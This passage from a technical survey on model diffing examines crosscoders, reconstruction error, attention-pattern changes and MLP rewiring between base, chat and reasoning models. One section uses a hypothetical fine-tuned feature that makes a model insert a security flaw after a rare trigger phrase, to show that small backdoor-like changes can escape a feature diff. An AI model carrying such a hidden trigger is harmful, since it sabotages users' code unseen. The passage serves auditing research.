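Minder and colleagues ran this test on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, at layer 13 of 26. They used 512 chats, with user requests from an existing dataset and answers written by the chat model. At layer 13 they replaced the chat model's activations with a substitute, a technique known as patching, and let the chat model's remaining layers continue from there. They then compared the resulting next-token probabilities $p$ with the chat model's usual ones $q$, using the KL divergence:

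$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $t$, and the result is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Three of the substitutes combine the parts defined above:

| Name | Reconstruction from | Error from | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | base model | base model | $\hat{h}^{\text{base}} + \varepsilon^{\text{base}} = h^{\text{base}}$ |
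| All | chat model | base model | $\hat{h}^{\text{chat}} + \varepsilon^{\text{base}}$ |
| Error | base model | chat model | $\hat{h}^{\text{base}} + \varepsilon^{\text{chat}}$ |

The None condition sets the size of the gap, because the chat model's upper layers receive only base-model activations. Taking both parts from the chat model would restore its own activations and close the gap completely.

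All, which uses everything the crosscoder learned about the chat model, closed 59 percent of the gap over full responses, and Error closed slightly more. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) puts both at about 60 percent. So over a full response, the part of the activations that a feature diff leaves out influenced the output at least as much as the part it covers. The crosscoder with the length penalty and the BatchTopK crosscoder gave almost the same results. The pattern also held for the length-penalty crosscoder on 700,000 tokens of chatbot conversations, although Gemma had not written the answers there.

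The results were different at the start of a response. On the second to tenth tokens, All closed 78 percent of the gap, and Error did more than twice as badly as All. The researchers left out the first token because it would have favoured another substitute they were testing. These early tokens matter a lot because the KL divergence there was more than three times the average over full responses.

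Template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, explain part of this. About 40 percent of the chat-exclusive latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder are active mainly on them. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's on template tokens alone closed as much of the gap as using the most chat-specific half of the ranked latents, or slightly more. Template tokens occur in every chat, which may be why the dictionary covers them well. If so, a feature diff is more likely to show why a model starts to refuse than why it goes wrong late in a long answer.

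The All test is also generous because it includes every latent, even shared ones, while someone reading a diff sees far fewer. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative decoder norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder and tested the upper and lower halves separately. On the early tokens, the upper half closed 50 percent of the gap and the lower half 6 percent, compared with 78 percent for the whole dictionary. Even the upper half has 1,588 latents, whereas only 134 in the entire crosscoder pass the usual cut-off of 0.9 for an exclusive latent.

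### Why the shares add up to more than 100 percent

Error closed about 60 percent by itself. That and the 59 percent add up to about 119 percent, so the 59 percent doesn't imply that the other 41 percent lies in the error.

They overlap because KL divergence does not grow in proportion to the change in activations. For small changes it grows roughly with the square. Let $a$ be the shift in the model's output that comes from swapping the reconstruction, and $b$ the shift that comes from swapping the error. With None, the whole shift $a + b$ is missing, so the KL divergence is roughly proportional to $\|a+b\|^2$. All leaves $\|b\|^2$ and Error leaves $\|a\|^2$. The two closed shares then add up to

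$$1 + \frac{2\,a \cdot b}{\|a+b\|^2}$$

The two percentages add up to exactly 100 only if the shifts are at right angles. If the shifts are equal in size and point the same way, each one closes 75 percent of the gap, for a total of 150 percent. If they partly cancel, the total is below 100 percent.

Applied to the measured figures, this approximation gives two shifts that are nearly equal in size and partly aligned, each contributing about half of the total. The estimate is rough because replacing a whole layer's activations is not a small change. The substituted activations are also mixtures that neither model would produce, and the mismatch between their two parts may cause some of the remaining KL divergence. Even so, "about half" describes the result over full responses better than 41 percent does.

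### Changes above layer 13

That half is a share of the gap, not of everything chat training did. Every substitute, including None, went through the chat model's own upper layers, so whatever fine-tuning changed in those layers was present in all the conditions and added nothing to the gap.

An informal experiment by Dumas and colleagues suggests that the upper layers matter. They gradually replaced the base model's layers with the corresponding layers of the chat model. With half of the layers replaced, the hybrid began to follow instructions, but early hybrids named ChatGPT and OpenAI when asked who had trained them. The answer became Gemma and Google only after the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25. A diff at layer 13 could account for all the behaviour that differs at that layer and still miss how the model came to give its own name.

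### How training hides a concept

Some of the error is a by-product of the penalty on length. Minder and colleagues call the most damaging form Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and strength $s$ in the base model, and the latent's activation stays at 1. Training chooses the length $c$ of the base direction to minimise

$$(s - c)^2 + \lambda c,$$

which gives $c = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda$ at one third, any concept weaker than one sixth in the base model loses its base direction entirely. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, and the base model's weaker version of the concept goes into $\varepsilon^{\text{base}}$. The penalty also shortens the chat direction by a sixth, and that sixth goes into $\varepsilon^{\text{chat}}$.

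In Latent Decoupling, a concept stays in the base model's reconstruction, but other latents represent it there, so the list of latents is misleading. In the simplest case, a pair of exclusive latents can replace one shared latent without changing the loss.

Latent Scaling, the test that Minder and colleagues use to check exclusive latents, detects both problems. It takes a latent's chat direction and asks how much of it best fits some target $y$, over many tokens $x_i$. The answer is a single number:

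$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\left(d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot y_i\right)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

Using the base model's activations as the target gives $\beta^{\text{base}}$, and using the chat model's gives $\beta^{\text{chat}}$. The ratio $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 for a latent that is truly specific to the chat model and near 1 for one that both models use equally. To find which part of the activations contains the concept, the researchers repeat the calculation separately on the reconstructions and the errors. A high ratio in the reconstructions points to Latent Decoupling, while a high ratio in the errors, with the latent's own contribution added back, points to Complete Shrinkage.

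They applied the test to five pairs of models and counted an exclusive latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6:

| Models compared | Exclusive latents, length penalty | False | Exclusive latents, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
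| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further RL | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

The counts cover only latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model. BatchTopK improves the labels. With it, a reader of the Gemma diff gets 133 sound entries instead of about a thousand sound ones mixed with two thousand false ones.

Explaining more variance does not bring the missing behaviour into the dictionary. On Gemma, the BatchTopK crosscoder explained more variance than the other crosscoder, yet the "All" intervention closed the same share of the gap with both. Minder and colleagues list the behaviour left in the reconstruction error as a key limitation of their improved method.

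The last two rows show another effect of the repair. The BatchTopK crosscoder found no latents exclusive to the later Qwen model, which Nvidia produced with a long course of reinforcement learning meant to develop its reasoning. Even under a looser test, a ratio below 0.4, only two latents qualified. An empty list is weak evidence that nothing changed, because training could have changed which old features the model uses and when, or the changes could lie in the reconstruction error, or both.

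### Small changes and limited room

The BatchTopK crosscoder still favours shared latents, because it limits how many latents can be active and selects them by their combined benefit to both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. When they selected latents separately for each model, they found more exclusive latents but also more Latent Decoupling, and no more latents that were truly chat-specific.

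This competition can begin even when a crosscoder has more latents than there are features to find. In the artificial-data experiment by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, latents were already in short supply with 1,024 of them for 700 true features.

When the dictionary has too few latents for every feature, a small change is unlikely to get its own. A latent for a shared feature of strength 1 that is active on one token in a hundred removes a squared error of 1 in each model when the feature is active, or 0.02 per token on average. Fine-tuning might add a new feature of the same strength that is active on only one token in 100,000, such as one that makes the model insert a security flaw after a rare phrase. A latent for that feature removes 0.00001 per token, which is 2,000 times less. If the new feature is only a tenth as strong, the benefit shrinks by another factor of 100. Training will use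 the latent for the shared feature, and the new one will either join a latent that mixes several features or stay in the error.

This calculation does not include the feature's effect on the model's output. *Delta-Crosscoder*, which adds a loss term for the difference between the models, is motivated by the same concern that a small shift in the activations can have a large effect on behaviour.

The shortage is most likely to affect small changes that need a latent of their own. If fine-tuning slightly rotates the direction of an old feature, the existing latent can represent the change, because it has a separate direction for each model.

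### Dark matter in single models

Researchers had noticed reconstruction error in ordinary SAEs before anyone measured it in a model diff. The error fell as SAEs grew larger, but it seemed to level off above zero. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined the remaining error in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using about 247,000 activations.

They first used a linear regression to predict the error from the activation. The regression explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and between 70 and 95 percent of the variance in its squared length. It would have failed if the error were noise unrelated to the activation. Large and small SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

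A larger dictionary shrank the predictable part of the error. In the middle layers, the remainder stayed about the same size as long as the number of active latents did. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, give the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For a dictionary with $n$ latents, the unexplained share of the variance is

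$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

This comes to about 31 percent for 16,000 latents and 22 percent for a million, with an extrapolated floor of 18.6 percent. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has proved the remaining error is irreducible. They also warn that predictable error need not consist of interpretable features.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether the two parts of the error matter to the model. They replaced the layer 20 activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which made the model worse at predicting text, and added back one part of the error at a time. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, so the hard-to-predict part was no less useful to the model for its size. However, SAEs trained on that part reconstructed it less well and found somewhat less interpretable latents.

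Later work has found other ways to measure what a dictionary leaves out. Circuit-tracing methods follow the influence of features through a model and represent reconstruction errors as separate nodes in a graph. In an 18-layer model that Shi and colleagues discuss, 39 percent of the weighted influence from input to output ran through error nodes, even with 10 million latents. The share was 63 percent with a separate dictionary for each layer and the same total number of latents. Other researchers severely disrupted a circuit by removing its residual-stream error nodes. The percentages measure paths through a graph, so they can't be compared directly with Gemma's KL divergence, but they also show that activity the dictionary fails to reconstruct plays a large role.

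A dictionary can even contain the right direction for a feature and still leave that feature in the error. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on artificial data with known features and checked the 22 features whose directions the SAE had matched with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the matching latents were never active when their feature was present, and in a degraded one, up to 17 were never active. Comparing directions alone would count all of these features as found.

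### Is the error mostly noise?

The reconstruction error is large, but part of it probably doesn't matter to behaviour. Dumas and colleagues trained an SAE directly on the difference between Gemma's chat and base activations. It explained only 82 percent of the variance in its target, compared with 91 percent for an SAE trained on the chat model alone. Yet its reconstruction closed 88 percent of the KL gap, while its error closed only 30 percent. They take this as a hint that some of the difference in activations has no effect on behaviour.

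The patching experiment shows that the crosscoder's error is not all noise. Swapping in the error moved the output 60 percent of the way toward the chat model's, which pure noise would not have done. The SAE trained on differences supports the same conclusion. At the same layer, it captured behaviour that the crosscoder had left in its error, which shows that a dictionary can represent that behaviour.

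A better defence is that the error repeats what the dictionary already contains. If the latents have the right directions but are consistently too weak, the missing strength goes into the error. Swapping the error would change behaviour, but a reader of the diff would have missed no concept. Such weakening is common in SAEs trained with a length penalty. When Bal readjusted the active latents in one of these SAEs, their strengths rose by 22.5 percent and the adjustment recovered 91 percent of the reconstruction gap. In an SAE that instead limits the number of active latents, strengths changed by only 0.05 percent.

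If weak latents were the main reason for the result on Gemma, the error should therefore have mattered much less in the BatchTopK crosscoder than in the one with the length penalty, but it did not. Engels and colleagues also checked for weakening in their SAEs, whose reconstructions were about 10 percent too short. The predictable part of the error would have pointed in nearly the same direction as the activation if it had only made up for this, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

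Other evidence suggests that an SAE's error matters only about as much as other realistic changes of the same size. In 2024 Gurnee found that SAE errors damaged a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. But according to Engels and colleagues, follow-up studies did not find this when the random change pointed from one real activation to another.

A component's share of the variance is a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. In an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that Shi and colleagues review, the researchers took a component with only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in a concept's representation and swapped it for another concept's. The other concept then appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remaining variance. In another study, the direction with the highest variance had almost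 no effect on the output after the first position, although an SAE used 593 latents to represent it.

Some of the error may be dense structure, meaning activity present on a large share of tokens. The sparsity constraints used in training discourage a dictionary from representing it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) proposes that much of the error consists of ordinary linear features the SAE has not learned, in which case a dictionary trained on a narrower range of text might recover them. Each explanation could hold for a different part of the error.

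Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense structure does quite a lot, so it isn't safe to ignore. They examined latents that are active on more than 10 percent of tokens in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. To test whether these latents were artifacts of SAE training, they removed the subspace the latents span from the activations and trained a new SAE. It learned almost no dense latents, so the dense activity comes from the model, not from SAE training. Some of the original dense latents track the position in a sentence or paragraph. Others help control how certain the model is about the next token. Removing one pair of these changed the spread of the model's predictions much more than removing random latents did.

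These are dense features that an SAE learned, so they are only indirect evidence about what it leaves out. But a change in how certain a model is or how it keeps track of a long text could alter its behaviour without adding a concept to any list of features.

One group of dense latents would be hard to report even with a perfect reconstruction. Sun and colleagues found pairs of latents that seem to mark whichever topic is active in the current text. The same pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering along a latent's direction moved the model's continuation toward the matching topic of that passage. But when the researchers judged the results against examples from other passages, the share of unclear cases rose from at most 5 percent to between 53 and 80 percent. A feature diff gives each latent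 one description for all texts, and these latents may not have a description that holds across texts.

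## Can attention change while the features stay the same?

Fine-tuning can make an attention head attend to a different part of the text without changing any feature's direction, because the head's own weights determine where it attends. Suppose a chat model follows the developer's system instruction whenever it conflicts with the user's request, but follows the user after fine-tuning. Both versions may represent the two instructions identically and differ only in which one they attend to when they begin to answer.

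### Where a head reads and what it copies

A head's query-key half sets its attention pattern, and its value-output half determines what it copies from the positions it reads and how it writes the result into the residual stream.

The query-key half gives every pair of positions a score, and the softmax turns the scores into attention weights. If position $t$ is reading and position $s$ is an earlier one, the score is

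$$S_{ts} = h_t^\top W_{QK}\, h_s,$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights and includes the scaling by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, replace each activation with its dictionary reconstruction plus the reconstruction error. The score then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$S_{ts} = \sum_{i,j} f_i(t)\, f_j(s)\, w_{ij} + \text{bias and error terms}, \qquad w_{ij} = d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j$$

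The pair weight $w_{ij}$ is the amount that feature $i$ at the reading position and feature $j$ at the earlier position add to the score when both have strength 1. It depends on the two features' directions and on $W_{QK}$, so training can change it by changing only $W_{QK}$.

A change to $W_{QK}$ can affect one pair of features much more than others. If all feature directions have length 1, adding $c\, d_i d_j^\top$ to $W_{QK}$ raises the weight of the pair $(i,j)$ by $c$. The weight of another pair $(k,l)$ changes by only $0.01c$ if $d_k$ has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with $d_i$ and $d_l$ has the same similarity with $d_j$.

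Once the pattern $A$ is set, the value-output half adds the following to the residual stream at position $t$:

$$\sum_s A_{ts}\, W_O W_V\, h_s$$

The query-key and value-output halves of attention can partly compensate for each other. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) studied models with a single attention layer. When the query-key half learned faster than the value-output half, attention became more concentrated on the relevant tokens, but predictive performance stayed comparable. Different attention patterns therefore don't necessarily mean different behaviour.

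### A worked example

Suppose the system instruction asks for answers in French and the user asks for English. At the position where the answer begins, a feature for "an answer starts here" is active at strength 1. One earlier token carries a feature for "system instruction" and another carries a feature for "user instruction", each at strength 1. For simplicity, the head can attend only to these two tokens.

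In the base model, the pair weights are 2 for the system instruction and 0 for the user instruction. The system instruction gets an attention weight of

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} \approx 0.88,$$

and the user instruction gets the remaining 0.12. Fine-tuning changes the scores from (2, 0) to (0, 2), so the attention weights swap to 0.12 and 0.88. Nothing else in the model changes.

A crosscoder trained on the residual stream before this head finds no difference. Both models have identical activations there on every text, so a larger dictionary or more data would not help.

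After the head, the activations do differ. Suppose the value-output half copies the requested language to the answer position at full strength. The two language features keep their directions and exchange their strengths:

| Conversation | Feature at the answer position | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| System asks for French, user for English | French | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| | English | 0.12 | 0.88 |
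| System asks for English, user for French | French | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| | English | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Average of both | French | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | English | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The result of a feature diff at this point depends on the text used. If the system asks for French in every conversation, and the crosscoder has one latent per language, the French latent has a relative decoder norm of 0.07 and the English latent has one of 0.93. The usual cut-offs would classify French as removed by fine-tuning and English as added, although both models have both features.

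If the two kinds of conversation are equally common, the difference disappears from the list. The best single latent for French has the same direction and length in both models and an activation of 0.5 in every conversation. It scores 0.5 with a cosine similarity of 1, the same as a feature that fine-tuning didn't change. The swap becomes part of the reconstruction error, which now accounts for 37 percent of the feature's squared activity. A crosscoder with spare latents could avoid this error by giving each model its own latent for French, but that would again make an old feature look new.

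Ranking the latents of one frozen SAE by average activation would miss the swap too, because the averages are equal. Within a single conversation each language feature differs by 0.76, but a changed MLP could produce the same difference.

Most ordinary text would not show the swap. When the system and user instructions specify the same language, the head copies that language at a total strength of 1, whichever instruction it attends to more. The comparison needs to include conversations where the two instructions conflict, and a general sample of web pages and chat logs may contain few of them.

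The example assumes that the head copies only the language. A real head might also copy a feature for "this came from the user", which would rise from 0.12 to 0.88 in every conversation, so an average would reveal the change.

### How much do attention patterns change?

Direct measurements show that attention patterns can change a great deal. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. For every head, they computed the KL divergence between the attention weights before and after training, averaged over reading positions and test examples.

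The swap in the worked example has a KL divergence of about 1.5. The average divergences were roughly 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and between about 0 and 1 in the larger Llama-2-7B. If a base model put all its attention on one token, a divergence of 7 would mean that the fine-tuned model gave that token less than a thousandth of its attention.

The size of a change in attention was a poor guide to its importance. Li and colleagues estimated which components the fine-tuned models relied on for each task and found them concentrated in a few layers, which were often not the layers where attention had changed most. A list of the heads whose attention patterns changed most could therefore include many that hardly matter and miss some that do.

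A head's attention pattern can also change when its weights barely change. *DeformAr* (2025) compares a language model before and after it was fine-tuned to recognise names of people, places and organisations in Arabic and English. The attention patterns shifted substantially, but the attention weights learned in training stayed relatively stable. Small changes to $W_{QK}$ may explain part of this. Earlier layers also supply different activations, so the same head computes different scores.

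If a head attends to new positions because an earlier feature has become stronger, a feature diff at the earlier layer might find the cause. But if $W_{QK}$ itself has changed, as in the worked example, a diff of the features before the head will show no difference.

Evidence from instruction-following models points partly to the earlier layers. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned Llama models on tasks such as answering in capital letters. The most important heads in the tuned model attended substantially more to the instruction than the same heads in the base model did, which is the kind of change the worked example describes. Switching off a few of these heads badly damaged performance.

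The researchers then tried to restore the tuned model's internal signal for following the instruction by moving parts of the tuned model into the base model. Moving the important heads recovered little of the behaviour, while moving a set of neurons in the early MLPs recovered much more. They think early MLP neurons produce the signal, heads in the middle layers collect and route it, and later neurons turn it into output. If so, much of the change in attention comes from a change in what the heads receive. However, the researchers moved only each head's query and output weights, because several heads can share the same key and value weights, so the test could miss the effects of changes to those shared weights.

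### Heads that appear during reasoning training

Reasoning models are another place to look for changes in attention, because they are trained to work through long solutions and must keep returning to earlier steps. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for attention heads that become important during this training. They compared Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to distilled versions, which had been trained to imitate the written reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They also trained the 1.5B model themselves, once with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and once with reinforcement learning.

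For each model, the researchers estimated which internal connections mattered most to its answers and kept the strongest as a circuit. They called an attention head emergent if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the original's. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the original 1.5B model's circuit had 56 heads. Distillation added 32 emergent heads, supervised fine-tuning 34, and reinforcement learning 19 or 20, depending on the training problems. With supervised fine-tuning, most emergent heads stayed in the circuit once they appeared. During reinforcement learning, heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell.

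To test whether the new heads mattered, Park and colleagues set the output of about 5 to 10 heads at a time to zero. The table gives the percentage of problems the distilled models then solved. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The heads in the last row of each group come from a circuit for answering trivia questions.

| Distilled model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
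|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| | emergent reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| | heads only in the original's circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| | trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| | emergent reasoning heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| | heads only in the original's circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
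| | trivia heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

Removing the emergent heads had mixed results. In the 1.5B model, it lowered every score, but removing the original model's heads lowered the score more on two of the four tests. In the 7B model, removing the emergent heads raised the AIME 2024 score by 13 points, and removing trivia heads raised it by 10. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the 1.5B model's drop from 30.0 to 26.6 amounts to one problem.

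Setting a head's output to zero is also a harsh test, because later layers then receive activations that never occurred in training. A gentler method replaces the output with its average. In a pilot on AMC problems, this method lowered the 1.5B model's score from about 60 to about 50, whether the researchers applied it to reasoning heads or to the original model's heads.

A head may also look new because the two circuits were found on different text. Each model's circuit came from a contrast between its own style of answer and the other model's. Park and colleagues' own results for Qwen3-8B, which can reason at length or answer directly, show that the effect of changing the text can be large. The circuit contained many more heads with the reasoning mode off than with it on, although the weights were the same.

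*Thinking Sparks!* also measures which heads matter, but not which tokens they attend to. A head can enter a circuit because its attention pattern has changed, because it copies different information, or because later layers have started using output it already produced. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that training changes the roles of existing heads, but weak evidence that it changes their attention patterns.

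### Does the change lie in the MLPs?

A more direct test is to give a model the other version's attention and see how it behaves. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the reasoning version of it distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The hybrid takes its MLPs from the base model and all its other weights, including attention and embeddings (the starting vectors for tokens), from the reasoning model.

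The base model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's on 39.2 percent of 5 million tokens that the reasoning model had written. The hybrid's differed on 28.5 percent, so the new attention and embeddings removed about a quarter of the disagreement. But the hybrid did little reasoning. Its answers averaged about 1,200 tokens, while the reasoning model's ran from around 4,000 to 13,000 depending on the test.

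The researchers then added a transcoder adapter to every layer of the hybrid. An adapter is a small network with sparse features, much like a dictionary, that runs beside the base MLP and learns what fine-tuning added to it. With $T_\ell$ for the adapter, each layer computes

$$\hat h'_\ell = \hat h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\text{reasoning}}_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1}), \qquad \hat h_\ell = \hat h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}^{\text{base}}_\ell(\hat h'_\ell) + T_\ell(\hat h'_\ell)$$

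The adapters cut the disagreement to between 13.6 and 9.2 percent, depending on how many features could be active. Answers became as long as the reasoning model's, and the adapters typically recovered 50 to 90 percent of the accuracy gain from reasoning training. Fine-tuning the hybrid's MLPs in full, without any sparsity, cut the disagreement to 8.5 percent.

The hybrid had all the attention changes and still did not reason. This is evidence that, for this pair, a change in attention alone does not explain the new behaviour. A method that describes only the MLPs can therefore capture much of what reasoning training did.

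But the equation uses the reasoning model's attention throughout, so no adapter feature describes how that attention differs from the base model's. The hybrid shows that the new attention is not enough by itself, but it doesn't show whether the new MLPs would work without it.

Experiments in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (Shao and Wu, 2025) suggest that the reasoning model's MLPs would not work well in the base model on their own. In the 1.5B version of the same pair, moving only those MLPs into the base model made it write repetitive nonsense and solve no AIME 2024 problems, although the original base model had solved 6.7 percent. At 7B, the same change also made performance significantly worse. The MLPs and the rest of the model changed together during training, and neither set of changes works well alone.

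Such transplants are crude. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, about 32 percent of the hybrid's answers broke down into repetition, compared with 0.2 percent of the reasoning model's. A transplant can fail because the moved part does not fit the rest of the model, even if that part contains much of the ability. Hu and colleagues tried putting example solutions in the prompt and retraining the hybrid's normalisation weights, which rescale activations between layers, but neither made the hybrid reason.

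Hu and colleagues' analysis of hesitation shows how attention may contribute to a behavior without appearing in the list of features. The reasoning model often writes "Wait" and reconsiders. They traced this to two groups of adapter features, one that promotes such words and one that is active on formatting tokens in the prompt. Adding only the prompt features to the hybrid produced 0.2 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens, adding only the word features produced 1.5, and adding both produced 8.2. The prompt features are active long before the model writes "Wait", so attention has to carry their effect forward. In this experiment it was always the reasoning model's attention, and the adapter features don't reveal whether the base model's attention would have done the same.

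Results from other models also make it hard to generalise. In the 1.5B pair, Shao and Wu moved only the output weights of the attention layers, $W_O$, from the reasoning model into the base model. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 6.7 to 20 percent, close to the reasoning model's 23.3 percent. When they moved the query, key and value weights instead, accuracy fell to zero. At 7B, moving the output weights brought no notable improvement.

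They then trained a 32B model on 1,000 worked solutions while freezing most of its weights. Training only the attention output weights, the embeddings, the output layer and the normalisation weights raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.7 to 36.7 percent. Training every weight gave the same AIME score but better results on science questions. Where a new ability is located therefore depends partly on which weights training can change. These results suggest that the value-output half of attention matters more than the query-key half, but attention patterns can change even when the query and key weights are frozen, because heads in later layers compute new scores when an earlier layer writes something new.

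Both studies also concern reasoning, learned mostly by imitating long solutions to math problems. That training has to teach a model to write thousands of tokens in a new style. Training a model to prefer one source of instructions over another is much closer to changing which tokens it attends to, and might depend far more on the query-key half of attention. The experiments on Qwen do not test this.

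### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found in *Progress on Attention* that dictionaries trained on the outputs of attention layers contain interpretable features but do not help explain how attention patterns form. They also tried to learn matching query and key features directly from the patterns. These features were often interpretable, but it was hard to reproduce the patterns accurately with only a few of them active.

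The expansion into feature pairs is more practical because it uses an ordinary SAE of the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Certain heads read from the right option because a "correct answer" feature was active on its tokens. To test this, the researchers weakened that feature on the right option and added it to a wrong one, only in the input to attention, and observed how the model's answer changed. The model also answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one at the reading position moved attention between heads that respond to matching and mismatching properties, and the answer changed to "No".

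All of these cases concern a single model, but the same sum could compare two. With one dictionary for both models, the change in a pair's contribution to the score splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{f_i^{\text{base}} f_j^{\text{base}} \left(w_{ij}^{\text{ft}} - w_{ij}^{\text{base}}\right)}_{\text{changed pair weight}} + \underbrace{\left(f_i^{\text{ft}} f_j^{\text{ft}} - f_i^{\text{base}} f_j^{\text{base}}\right) w_{ij}^{\text{ft}}}_{\text{changed feature activity}}$$

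The whole change in the worked example is in the pair weights, but in the instruction-tuned Llama models, a good part of the change may be in the feature activity. This kind of comparison would distinguish a head that has a new reading rule from one that applies its old rule to new input.

A dictionary of 16,000 latents has 256 million possible pairs for every head. One can calculate a table of these pairs directly from the weights, as the LessWrong post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* does for one layer of Gemma 2, but it would be too long to read in full. Looking only at pairs that are active on a given text makes the list much shorter, but this again requires text that contains the relevant conflict. The error terms can also be large. In the multiple-choice case, they prevented Kamath and colleagues from tracing how the model had computed the "correct answer" feature.

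A change in a score may not change the attention pattern either, because positions compete for attention. If fine-tuning raised the scores in the example from (2, 0) to (5, 3), the weights would stay at 0.88 and 0.12. Kamath and colleagues regard this competition as a limitation of their method, which explains each score but does not automatically find why a head ignored the other positions. Heads can also compensate for one another. The researchers often had to intervene on 3 to 10 percent of all heads to change the model's behaviour, and they suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop reading from a token.

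Other researchers look for a smaller set of directions that control attention. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts, some of which correspond to categories of meaning. Either approach might make model comparisons easier to read than a table of millions of pairs.

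In February 2026, Hu and colleagues still described using sparse attention methods to compare models as an open question. The closest published comparison is *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), which measures how each head's attention changed when a model learned to judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the existing weights. After training, heads in layers 8 to 22 attended more between the query and the document, while attention to matching words generally fell from layer 11 onward. These head-by-head results are easy to interpret, but the researchers chose the three text properties they measured in advance, so the comparison could not reveal a new attention pattern they hadn't thought to measure.

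## Can a model rewire its circuits out of unchanged features?

Fine-tuning can change what a feature causes without changing the feature itself. Attention moves information between positions, but the MLPs, which combine earlier features into later ones, largely determine how the model uses that information. If an MLP's weights change, a feature that used to trigger a refusal can stop doing so, even though the model represents both the request and the refusal exactly as before.

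### The weight between two features

Take a feature $i$ at an early layer, with direction $d_i$, and a feature $j$ at a later layer. The dictionary detects feature $j$ with an encoder vector $e_j$. If feature $i$ becomes slightly stronger, the early activations move along $d_i$, and the layers in between turn that movement into a change in the later activations. For small changes, a matrix $J$ of derivatives describes this step. The effective weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$ is

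$$w_{i \to j} = e_j^\top J\, d_i,$$

the amount by which the input to feature $j$ rises for each unit of feature $i$.

The role of the MLP is easiest to see with a single one between the two layers. An MLP consists of many neurons. In a simple version, neuron $n$ has an input vector $r_n$, which determines when it activates, and an output vector $o_n$, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation $\sigma(r_n \cdot h)$. The effective weight is then

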